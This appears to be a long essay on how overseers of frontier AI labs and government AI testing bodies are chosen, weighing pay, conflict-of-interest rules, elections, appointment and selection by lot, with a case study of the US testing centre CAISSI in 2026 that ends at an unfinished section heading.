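Founders choose themselves, so the only candidates are people who decide to start a lab. Suppose ten people could each found one, and each makes a sincere but imperfect estimate of how much good it would do. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the most optimistic of the ten will on average overestimate by 1.54 standard deviations of the error. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build, or doubt that they are the right people to build it, mostly don't start one. Founders may know things that the doubters don't, and some may be right that they would be more careful than whoever took their place. But we should expect people who run labs to be more confident than equally well-informed people who don't, even if they are all honest.

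The main difficulty in recruiting overseers is that the labs want the same people and can pay them far more. *Research Scientist Compensation Across Frontier Tech*, a ranking by the job board Zero G Talent, puts median yearly pay for research scientists at $370,000 at OpenAI and $331,000 at Anthropic. These figures are rough, because the ranking covers only 219 jobs at 93 companies. In June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post, paying £65,000 to £145,000, to help keep its evaluations reliable as models improve. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of that range is about $190,000, a little over half the Anthropic figure, though labs may pay less in London than in San Francisco. In the United States, CAISSI's whole budget of $10 million would cover 27 research scientists at OpenAI's median, leaving nothing for computers or other staff.

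The Danish evidence suggests that such a gap could have one benefit, since people who accept it probably care less about money. The Indian result is a warning about what might happen as the posts become more powerful. A regulator who could block a release would have much more to sell than a tester who only writes reports, even if the payment were a good job later.

Many qualified people also have ties to the companies they would oversee. Only a few organisations train frontier AI, so anyone with first-hand experience of the work has probably been employed by one of them and may still own its shares. Figures on how many people move between the labs and the testing institutes are hard to find, but Paul Christiano, for example, has served on bodies overseeing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

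### Ways to get a better pool

Governments probably can't match the labs' pay, but the evidence suggests they don't need to. In the Mexican programme, raising pay by a third increased acceptances by about a third. The higher salary was good for those poor areas, but only about 17% above applicants' average pay in their last jobs. Moderate raises also seem to reduce honesty among candidates only slightly. Barfort and colleagues estimate that each extra 1,000 kroner of public pay would shrink the difference in cheating by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so closing the whole starting-pay gap would remove only two or three points out of about nine. The candidates lost through a raise are those who lose the job to better-paid applicants, which shouldn't matter much if honesty is assessed well.

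Institutions can also offer influence and good colleagues. The AI Security Institute advertises its "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and describes its team as the best-funded of its kind. If Caselli and Morelli are right about colleagues, each strong hire makes the next one easier, and each loss of a strong colleague makes it harder. The removal of the AI researcher Collin Burns from CAISSI probably did not encourage others to apply.

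Approaching people who did not apply takes little effort and is probably neglected, especially for boards. Serving seriously as a director takes many hours, and the most capable people are already busy. They may well hesitate when asked, and never answer an advertisement. But selectors might approach only their friends, which leads to patronage, the filling of posts by loyalty or personal connection. They can reduce that risk by also advertising openly and asking people outside their circle for names. In Zambia, changing a few lines on a poster changed who applied, so the wording of the advertisement deserves care too.

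Rules against conflicts of interest shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose a rule excludes five of the ten candidates in the earlier example. If those five are no better or worse than the others, the expected gain from choosing the top scorer falls from 0.62 to 0.47, a modest loss in exchange for independence. But people with experience at a lab may be more capable than the rest. If the remaining five are on average 0.25 standard deviations below the original pool, the gain falls to about 0.2. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the loss depends much more on who is excluded than on how many.

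A divestment rule, which makes appointees sell their shares in AI companies, is usually better than a ban on anyone who has owned them, because it removes the direct financial interest and keeps the expertise. It loses candidates who expect the shares to rise a great deal, some of whom would have been excellent. Someone who sells $1 million of shares that later triple in price has given up $2 million. Still, willingness to sell shows that a candidate will make a real sacrifice for the post. A government can reduce this financial loss by deferring tax on the sale. Divestment doesn't remove loyalty to old colleagues, or the hope of going back to work with them.

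A cooling-off period deals with those ties by requiring a gap between working for a lab and overseeing it. If the gap comes before the appointment, the overseer's knowledge is a year or two out of date, which is a serious problem in AI. If it comes afterwards, the overseer's knowledge is current, but taking the post means giving up more pay. A researcher who could earn $370,000 at a lab but earns $190,000 in government gives up about $540,000 over three years. A two-year ban on returning to any lab raises that to $900,000, if the researcher earns the government salary elsewhere in the meantime. A ban limited to companies the person actually supervised would deter fewer candidates, although the head of a testing institute might have supervised all of them. The government could instead pay part of the difference during the ban, which would be a small expense compared with the harm of having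 an overseer who is hoping for a job at a lab.

For a technical post in government, it seems best to raise pay, search actively for candidates, require divestment and put the cooling-off period after service. A trustee who works a few hours a month needs less pay, but the case for divestment is just as strong.

Selectors may not notice that their pool is weak, because they never meet the people who stayed out. One sign is a post that stays empty for a long time, as the trustees' seat on Anthropic's board did for at least five months and the permanent directorship of CAISI has. Another is the same few people turning up at one institution after another. Neither is conclusive, since a selector may leave a seat empty on purpose, and someone may get several offers because they are outstanding. It would help to know how many people the selector approached, how many refused and why. If most of those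 who refused mentioned pay or having to sell their shares, the selector would know which rule to reconsider.

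## Election by voters and choice by lot

Voters currently fill none of the posts that directly control frontier AI, but they fill many other technical posts. Some American states and cities elect judges, treasurers, insurance commissioners and the officials who set electricity prices. Choice by lot, which ancient Athens used for most of its offices, picks someone at random from a pool of candidates.

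### What elections do

Elections can improve government in two ways. Voters can pick better people and remove bad ones, and officials who want another term have a reason to behave well in the meantime. These effects partly work against each other. Suppose a share *h* of candidates are honest and always serve the public. Dishonest ones steal when the prize is large enough, but with probability *b* they behave well in their first term in order to win a second. If voters re-elect everyone who served them well, the chance that a re-elected official is honest is

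*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *b*)

Suppose half the candidates are honest, and a share *b* of the dishonest ones behave well in their first term to win re-election. If *b* is 0.2, 83% of re-elected officials are honest. If *b* is 0.8, officials behave much better in the first term, but only 56% of those re-elected are honest, because voters can't tell most of the dishonest officials from the honest ones. More dishonest officials then reach their last term, when they no longer have re-election as a reason to behave well.

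*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) tested this in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The auditors found, for example, that the town of Itapetinga had posted its calls for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

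Ferraz and Finan read the audit reports for 476 municipalities. Corruption affected 7.4% of the audited money under second-term mayors and 5.5% under first-term mayors, who could still seek re-election. They put corruption 27% lower under first-term mayors, and the gap grew slightly when they adjusted for differences between the mayors and between the municipalities.

Second-term mayors might steal more for other reasons, such as having had longer to learn how. But the gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who had held the office before, and when they compared them only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election and were presumably just as good at politics. In places where the sitting mayor had narrowly won or lost the previous election, most estimates were larger but less precise. Second-term mayors therefore seem to have stolen more mainly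 because of their incentives, even though voters had already approved of them once.

Elections disciplined mayors only for what voters could see. The auditors also recorded less visible failings, such as badly stored medicine, out-of-date school lunches and health money spent on other things, and first-term mayors did no better on these.

The gap was also small in places with local media or public prosecutors, and much larger in places without them. One explanation is that the press and the courts restrain mayors in both terms, so elections have less effect on how they behave.

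Voters use information about honesty when they get it in time. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2006), Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited after it. Publishing an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in places with a radio station.

### Which decisions suit elected officials

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when the public should decide something itself, when it should elect somebody to decide, and when it should leave the decision to an official who doesn't face re-election. Their model has two decisions, one before an election and one after, each with a right and a wrong option. Voters have an opinion about which option is right, and it is correct with probability *p*. The official knows which option is right, shares the public's aims with probability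 *c*, and otherwise prefers the wrong option.

If voters can't tell how an official's decision turned out before they vote again, officials who care more about keeping the job than getting their own way will take the popular option, even when they know it is wrong. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. The public gets no benefit from what these officials know and learns nothing about their aims, because good and bad officials act alike.

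Officials who care more about the decision than the job follow their own view. Voters then re-elect those who made the popular choice and replace the others. Voters sometimes dismiss a good official who was right when the public was wrong, but on average they improve their chances of a good second decision.

The table gives the results for *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7, invented values for a technical question on which public opinion is only a little better than a coin toss.

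| Who decides | Right decisions expected, out of two |
|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An unelected official | 1.40 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office, when voters see no results before the election | 1.30 |
| An elected official who cares more about the decision than the job, when voters see no results | 1.44 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office, when voters will very probably see the results | 1.70 |

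Elections can therefore produce the best outcome or a mediocre one, depending largely on whether the results of a decision become clear before the next vote. When they do, even a badly motivated official has a reason to get the first decision right.

Technical questions raise a further problem because answering them takes work. Elected officials may lose their jobs for acting on what they find, so they have less reason than unelected officials to do that work and may prefer to spend the effort on opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions should go to unelected officials. But a decision may be so important that an elected official cares more about making it well than about staying in office. Their example is whether to go to war. Blocking a dangerous AI model might also qualify, provided the official recognised how much was at stake.

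Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, reach a similar conclusion about technical work by a different route. They assume that results depend on an official's ability, effort and luck, and that nobody can separate the three. Elected officials want results just good enough to win. Unelected officials want to seem as talented as possible to future employers and to others in their profession. Let *A* be the standard deviation of ability among possible officials and *N* the standard deviation of luck. If re-election and a reputation for talent are worth one unit each, the reward for a little extra effort is

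*A*² / (*A*² + *N*²) for an unelected official

1 / √(2π × (*A*² + *N*²)) for an elected one

| Spread of ability (*A*) | Spread of luck (*N*) | Unelected official's reward | Elected official's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

In an easy job, almost anyone would do about equally well, so good results are weak evidence of talent, and the elected official tries harder than the unelected one. In a difficult job, people differ more, so good results improve a reputation much more, while the election depends more on ability that the official can't change. Alesina and Tabellini stress that unelected officials in this model are not more gifted on average, but have a stronger incentive to appear gifted.

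The last row is probably the closest to AI safety, where ability varies widely but a careless decision may do no harm for years. Both kinds of official then have little reason to make an effort. In the first section's calculation, *d* is low, so it matters more whom the selector picks.

This argument is also difficult to apply to AI because it relies on professional peers who can recognise good work and reward it with better jobs. Many of an AI regulator's peers and possible future employers are at the labs, so an ambitious official might try to impress the companies.

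### Elected and appointed officials in the same job

Several studies have compared elected and appointed holders of the same post. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) looks at the state officials who regulate electricity prices. Governors also make decisions about schools, taxes and crime, and few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor loses few votes by appointing a regulator the power companies like. A candidate for regulator can campaign only on electricity prices, so has a strong reason to side with consumers.

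They compared about 40 states that kept the same selection method from 1960 to 1997. In a summary also called *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley (2002) reports that households in states with elected regulators paid around $60 a year less at 1992 prices. Companies in those states were also less able to pass higher costs on to customers. Earlier research had mostly found little difference, but it generally compared states at a single point in time, so other differences between them could hide the effect. Evidence from other industries supports the newer result. For example, the shares of life insurers doing business in California fell sharply when voters there chose to make the insurance commissioner an elected official.

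States with elected regulators had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, possibly because low prices meant that companies earned less and invested less in the network. Besley calls this evidence only suggestive, but it resembles the Brazilian result, since every household sees its electricity bill but hardly anyone notices a decision to postpone maintenance.

By contrast, Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, found that California cities with appointed treasurers paid 19–31% less to borrow than those with elected ones. A treasurer manages the city's debt and can save money by replacing old loans with cheaper ones when interest rates fall. The study covered 352 cities, according to Chicago Policy Review's *IOU*.

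Well-run cities might be more likely to appoint their treasurers. To deal with this, Whalley's 2010 draft, *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, compared cities where a referendum on switching to appointment barely passed with cities where one barely failed, since the two groups should be much alike. Borrowing costs were 20–29% lower in the cities where it passed, close to the estimate for all cities. Most of the saving came from refinancing old debt, which requires skill and attention.

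The saving could have come from better treasurers or better incentives, and Whalley couldn't separate the two. He tried to collect treasurers' educational records, but too many cities had kept none. But eligibility differed greatly. An elected treasurer needed only to live in the city and, usually, have no criminal conviction, while a city that appointed its treasurer could hire an expert from anywhere.

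Judges are a harder case because people disagree about what makes a good judge. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2010), in *Professionals or Politicians*, measured how many opinions the judges on each state's highest court wrote and how often other courts cited them. Judged by citations, appointed judges wrote somewhat better opinions, but elected judges wrote more opinions and collected more citations in total over a given period. Elected judges also seemed just as independent. The 2007 working paper version defines independence as willingness to write opinions opposing colleagues from one's own party.

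This is a reasonable defence of elected judges, who settle more disputes for the public. It applies much less to a post whose holder makes a few decisions about dangerous models, because many adequate decisions would not make up for one very bad one. In *The Assault on the Assaulters of Judicial Elections*, Epstein grants that electing judges may lead the public to see courts as more legitimate, but argues that it has other disadvantages.

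*To Elect or to Appoint?* (Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum, 2013) found that judges shielded from voters had better information, were more likely to change their minds about a case and made fewer mistakes than judges who face voters. The study used almost 6,000 criminal rulings from 1995 to 1998, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Appointed judges more effective, U. research finds* (2013). There was no list of correct rulings, so the researchers inferred mistakes from a statistical model of how judges on the same court vote. The focus on criminal cases may partly explain the conflict with Choi and colleagues, since judges who face voters have a particular reason to avoid looking soft on crime.

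*Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality* (Ash and MacLeod, 2021) comes closest to separating the effect of how judges are selected from the effect of their incentives in office. Between 1947 and 1994, some states took party labels out of judicial elections or began to select judges on merit through commissions. Judges chosen under the old and new rules then served together on the same courts, with similar cases and the same current incentives. Judges chosen in nonpartisan elections or through commissions wrote opinions that later judges cited more often than the opinions of judges chosen in partisan elections. The problem may therefore be party labels rather than voters themselves, who may pay more attention to other information about the candidates when the ballot doesn't show a party.

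These studies don't show that elected officials are better or worse in general, but they suggest that elected officials do better when voters notice the results. Elected regulators did well on prices, for example, while appointed treasurers did well on refinancing, which gets little notice from voters. Elected judges are an exception because they wrote more opinions, which few voters are likely to track.

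### Would elections suit AI posts?

A decision about AI safety is more like refinancing a debt than setting an electricity price. The public would notice if a regulator delayed a popular model, but probably not if the regulator accepted weak tests. If the model caused no harm before the next election, the careless regulator would look better than the careful one. Maskin and Tirole's model suggests that an elected regulator would pander to voters, at least until an accident made the danger obvious.

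An election would also limit the pool, because candidates would have to campaign and might have to live in a particular state. The voters would be only a small share of the people affected. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that courts with elected judges make larger injury awards, possibly because these judges favour local voters over companies from elsewhere. An elected AI regulator in California might protect local jobs at the expense of people in other states and countries.

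The best argument for elections is that they guard against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies they oversee. Besley and Coate's reasoning seems to apply well to AI, because a president or governor deals with many other issues, and a few very rich companies care more about who regulates AI than most voters do. In an election for AI regulator, the candidates would at least have to explain how they would treat those companies.

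The earlier version of Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004) seems to conflict with Besley and Coate's view. It concludes that politicians are the better choice when small but powerful interests do not have a large stake in the outcome. The conflict is smaller than it seems because the two views concern different kinds of appointed official. Alesina and Tabellini have in mind an independent official who cares about professional reputation, whereas Besley and Coate's regulator owes the job to a politician who may want the industry's support. An elected regulator is probably less captured than an official who depends on a politician, but not necessarily less than an independent one. Companies can also pay for campaign advertising, which would matter more in a race for a minor office that most voters know little about.

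Voters should probably not choose the head of a testing institute or the members of a lab's safety committee. The case for electing an official who decides how strict the rules should be is stronger, because that decision depends partly on how much risk the public wants to accept. Elections for such a post would work better without party labels, and if an independent body published its findings about the official's decisions before the vote, as the Brazilian auditors did.

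### Choice by lot

Athens filled most public offices by lot in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. The Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's business, had fifty men drawn by lot from each of ten tribes to serve for a year. Before taking office, each man went through a public scrutiny of matters such as his citizenship, his treatment of his parents and his military service. At the end of the year, officials had to account for their conduct and for any money they had handled. But the Athenians elected their generals, and later their most important treasurers. They evidently thought a random draw was good enough for ordinary administration, but not for posts that required unusual skill.

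Venice used lots differently, to help select the people who elected its head of state, the doge. The Great Council first drew 30 of its members by lot and cut them to nine by a second draw. The nine elected 40 people, and another draw cut these to 12. The 12 elected 25, a draw cut these to nine, and those nine elected 45. A last draw cut the 45 to 11, who elected the 41 people who chose the doge, by at least 25 votes. Because lots helped decide who took part, a rich family couldn't know in advance whom to bribe. Venice kept this system from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797.

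A simpler way to combine the two methods is to draw the winner by lot from a vetted shortlist. Suppose again that there are ten candidates and the assessment has a correlation of 0.4 with true competence. Suppose too that a company has got one friendly candidate onto the shortlist, and has enough influence to get that person the post if somebody chooses the winner. The table shows what a draw would change.

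| How the winner is chosen | Expected gain in competence (standard deviations) | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer, or the company's friend if it uses its influence | 0.62 without interference | 100% |
| Draw from the best three | 0.43 | 33% |
| Draw from the best five | 0.30 | 20% |
| Draw from all ten | 0 | 10% |

Drawing by lot from the best three candidates gives up 0.19 standard deviations of competence and cuts the company's chance by two-thirds. This seems a good trade-off where capture is a serious worry and the top few candidates are hard to tell apart, but it is a poor one if a single candidate is far better than the rest. The protection also depends on who chooses the shortlist, and there is none if the company picks all three names.

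The draw itself must be hard to rig, which is fairly easy to arrange. Brazil drew the municipalities it would audit alongside its national lottery, and invited journalists and political parties to watch.

Experiments suggest that choosing by lot may have further benefits. In *Inspecting the Emperor's Clothes*, Haslam and colleagues (1998) asked small groups to rank objects by their usefulness for survival after an accident in the wild. Groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups that had picked their leader systematically. They suggest that selection can set the leader apart from the others and weaken the group's sense of working together. That may be right, but the task depended on sharing what ordinary people knew, and no leader needed years of training, so the result is little help in deciding who should judge evidence on AI safety.

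*How to Prevent Leadership Hubris?* (Berger and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which overconfident people who had won the leadership in a competition tended to use it for their own benefit. This tendency was much weaker when a competition produced only a shortlist and a draw picked the leader from it. People who know that luck helped them may find it harder to believe that they deserve special treatment. The finding is relevant to lab leaders, who are likely to be confident already, but a short experiment with small rewards can't show how someone would behave after years in charge of a very large company.

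Selection by lot gives officials no incentive to do well once in office, since good performance can't earn them another term. Athens dealt with this through short terms and a review at the end. Both would help with a modern post, but a one-year term is too short for a job that takes a year to learn.

Of the AI posts, a trustee's seat seems best suited to choice by lot. At Anthropic, a public draw from three or four vetted candidates would make it harder for the sitting trustees or the company to install a particular friend. The post of chief executive is much less suited to it, because the differences between candidates probably matter more there, and a board that hired its second or third choice by chance might soon regret it.

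### Citizens' assemblies

Modern governments use choice by lot mostly for citizens' assemblies. The organisers draw ordinary people at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject over several days and make recommendations.

Several such groups have considered AI. In 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought together 11 members of the British public around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit. That year, Meta and Stanford University also held discussions with over 1,500 people in four countries about how chatbots should behave. In 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing the future of AI in Europe. These groups could say what they wanted from companies and governments, but the organisers gave them no power to appoint anyone, stop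 a release or write a binding rule.

An assembly without such powers can still have influence if somebody has to respond to it. In 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum the next year. Nobody had a similar duty to put the AI panels' proposals to a vote.

Assemblies might be more useful for choosing overseers than for settling technical questions. Experts could draw up a shortlist of people able to do the job, and a randomly chosen panel could interview them in public and make the final choice. The panel members would have no career at a lab to protect, and a company couldn't approach them before the draw. They would find it hard to judge technical skill, so the experts would have to do that first. They would be better at judging whether a candidate gave straight answers, although even trained interviewers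 often get this wrong. The panel would also depend heavily on whoever briefed it, so the labs shouldn't be its only source of information about the candidates.

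## Appointment by politicians

Politicians choose the heads of most government bodies, including the ones that test and regulate AI. They can learn far more about a candidate than most voters would, and they can approach people who would never campaign for a job. But they may want somebody who will reward their supporters or keep quiet about bad news, and outsiders often can't tell why they chose one candidate over another.

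### Nomination, vetting and confirmation

US presidents and their staff fill about 4,000 political posts, and roughly 1,300 of these need Senate confirmation. White House staff look for candidates, the FBI checks their backgrounds and ethics officials review their finances. The president then nominates someone, a Senate committee questions the nominee, and the full Senate votes. Confirmation requires a simple majority.

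Senate confirmation takes a long time even when nothing goes wrong. President Trump nominated the engineer Arvind Raman to run the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent institute of the AI testing centre CAISSI, in October 2025, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). The Senate confirmed him on 18 May 2026 and he took office on 30 June (NIST, 2026). At the hearing, senators pressed him about money NIST had withheld from semiconductor programmes and about the government's stakes in private companies, according to AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy. The Senate Commerce Committee also sent him written questions, including one about a bill to give the testing centre a permanent basis in law. The Senate therefore had a chance to ask about AI testing, but testing is only a small part of the NIST director's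 job.

A president who doesn't want to wait for Senate approval can use an acting official. A 1998 law normally limits acting service in posts that need this approval to 210 days, with more time while the Senate considers a nominee. Many acting officials are experienced deputies who can keep an agency running. But staff and other agencies expect them to leave soon, which weakens their authority.

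The commerce secretary can pick the head of CAISI without Senate approval, so there is no hearing and the 210-day limit doesn't apply. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, selected CAISI's leaders when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, according to a Commerce Department announcement at the time.

Requiring confirmation would make it harder to appoint someone plainly unsuitable, but it wouldn't keep a good appointee in the job. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the administration removed her within a month. Before confirming her, senators had asked whether her views put her at odds with the health secretary, a longtime vaccine sceptic. NPR (2025) reported that she told them she valued vaccines and rigorous evidence but largely avoided those questions.

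### Loyalty and ability

Politicians have some good reasons to want loyal officials. Officials have a lot of discretion, and one who dislikes a policy can delay it or carry it out badly. Voters also chose the government partly for its policies. But insisting on loyalty shrinks the pool of candidates. The table uses the earlier example of ten candidates to show what a politician gives up by considering only the loyal ones, assuming that loyalty is unrelated to ability.

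| Loyal candidates out of ten | Expected gain in competence (standard deviations) | Loss compared with considering all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

If only three candidates are loyal, requiring loyalty is worthwhile only if it improves the official's work at least as much as an extra 0.28 standard deviations of competence would. Requiring loyalty sacrifices more competence if the ablest people feel the least need for a patron, and less if able people already tend to agree with the government.

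The results of appointing people for loyalty depend a good deal on what the politician means by it. Loyalty may mean agreeing with the government's policies, which an official can do without owing anyone a favour. It may also mean having donated to the party, and a donor may want a job but not care about policy. Hiring such a donor would be patronage, and the evidence on patronage is fairly discouraging.

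### What happens when politicians choose friends and supporters

In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), the economist Guo Xu studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. A minister in London, the colonial secretary, decided who governed which colony. Xu used family trees and school records to identify governors with social ties to the minister. Ministers changed while governors stayed in post, so a governor could have ties to one minister but not to his successor.

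British colonial governors got better-paid colonies while they had a connection to the minister. During those years they also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Xu compared the same governors with and without a connection, so a lack of ability can't explain the worse results. Connected governors probably had less to fear from doing the job badly. After Britain abolished patronage appointments, the gaps in promotion and performance between connected and unconnected governors disappeared.

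Patronage can also bring in less able people. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) used records of all public employees in Brazil from 1997 to 2014 to compare supporters of parties that narrowly won local elections with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. Supporters of the winners were much more likely to get public jobs, both in offices and in front-line services. Political considerations also led to the hiring of less competent people.

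Parties sometimes choose well. Swedish parties promoted their ablest members to mayor, perhaps because a poor mayor loses them votes. A party probably loses far fewer votes by giving a supporter an obscure job, and until something goes wrong, the head of an AI testing centre has a fairly obscure job.

David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) is closer to the AI case because it deals with the heads of US federal agencies. Lewis used the grades that George W. Bush's administration gave federal programmes for how well they were run. Programmes under political appointees got systematically lower grades than those under career civil servants. The appointees were better educated and had more management experience outside government, but neither of these predicted good grades. Career managers had more experience of running government bureaus and stayed longer, and both predicted good grades.

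Appointees may have run harder or more controversial programmes, and Lewis could adjust only for differences he could measure. But the grades came from the president's budget office, which had little obvious reason to mark down the president's appointees. The finding about management seems fairly convincing, though running a programme well is only part of an AI overseer's job.

### The case for political choice

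Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found that officials perform worse when they disagree with the government they serve. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration data, which often show a person's party. They looked at procurement officers, the civil servants who oversee government contracts. When a president of the other party takes office, an officer who agreed with the government no longer does, but the officer's ability and experience stay the same.

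Contracts overseen by officers who disagreed politically with the president had higher cost overruns, by 8% of the average overrun. Spenkuch and colleagues think the most likely reason is morale, meaning that people work less hard for a government they dislike. Many civil servants disagree with the president at any given time because, unlike political appointees, they aren't replaced when a new president takes office.

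This is the best argument for letting politicians choose at least some officials. Disagreement did harm even in procurement, where officers have detailed rules to follow and others can measure their results. The head of an AI regulator has much more discretion, so the harm could easily be greater. A regulator who thought the government's AI policy was foolish might enforce it half-heartedly, even if they were able and honest.

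Still, the effect on each contract was modest. If overruns averaged 10% of a contract's price (an invented figure), these officers' would average 10.8%. The study also measured the harm from disagreement but not the benefit of replacing people, and replacing them would lose useful experience if experience matters as much as Lewis found. A government can get much of the benefit of agreement by asking candidates whether they could carry out its policy in good faith, without asking whom they voted for.

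The argument is weaker for a testing institute. A regulator partly carries out policy, and reasonable people disagree about what the policy should be, but a tester is supposed to give the same answer about a model regardless of who is president.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the testing centre, then called CAISI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Burns lost the position within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department selected someone else. An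 official thanked him and gave no reason beyond a change of direction.

The vetting failed on either account. Burns's last employer was easy to discover, so anyone who considered it disqualifying should have objected before the department offered him the job. One legitimate concern was that he would have been testing his former colleagues' models, but he could have addressed it by selling any shares and staying out of decisions about Anthropic. The published accounts suggest that the objection came from hostility towards the company rather than from this conflict of interest.

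His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior research posts in the navy (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In early May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month the department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

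In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on the models it tested while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI and security. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. According to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

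The centre still published some work. In July it released an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with Britain's AI Security Institute, and warned that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. But in August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, complained that the centre had reportedly dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest work on Chinese models. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the president had told the centre, in his own AI plan, to study this and publish where appropriate.

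Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The administration didn't explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But in April the department had announced Fall as the centre's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. In October Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, as a vice president (CSIS, 2026).

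That month the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. The Information reported the plan, and Reuters relayed it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

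By 8 November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It still had no permanent director, sixteen weeks after the department had promised one.

### Independence or influence

Critics believe the centre's findings are under political control. The officials who decide AI policy, and who may want good relations with the companies, would also supervise the people who test the companies' models. A tester who has seen one director leave within days and another within months may hesitate to report unwelcome findings. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding, but outsiders can't easily check because they no longer see the findings.

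Suspicion of political interference does harm even when there is none. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and the centre's tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. If the centre always publishes what it finds, a model with a clean report has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If officials turn half of all warnings into clean reports, that chance rises to 13%. If the centre publishes nothing, the public has only the original 20% estimate. People who suspect interference should therefore trust a clean report less, even if it is honest.

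The administration's supporters can reply that the centre was independent but had little power. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The centre seems to have tested them days beforehand, but Transformer concludes that its results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest between officials and business leaders close to the president. Neither the companies nor other parts of the government had to listen to the centre. NDTV noted that in July the White House also left it out of a new programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

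This is a serious argument, because a warning that reaches the president's advisers in time can do more good than one posted on a website. The White House could also use the help, since several of its AI and technology advisers had left or were leaving by June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense too, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker.

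There is less reason so far to expect more money for the centre. Besides its regular budget, it has a $10 million loan spread over two years. Members of Congress drafted the bills that would give it $20 million or $100 million a year, and a basis in statute would also give it some protection from the White House. Meanwhile, taking three senior people from a very small organisation could weaken it.

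On balance, the critics' case is stronger, mainly because the centre could have had the influence without giving up publication. Its staff could brief the White House every day and still publish a summary of each test, with the dangerous details removed, on a date that no political official could change. The need for better coordination explains why the administration brought the staff closer, but not why it ended publication.

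### How Britain and the EU choose

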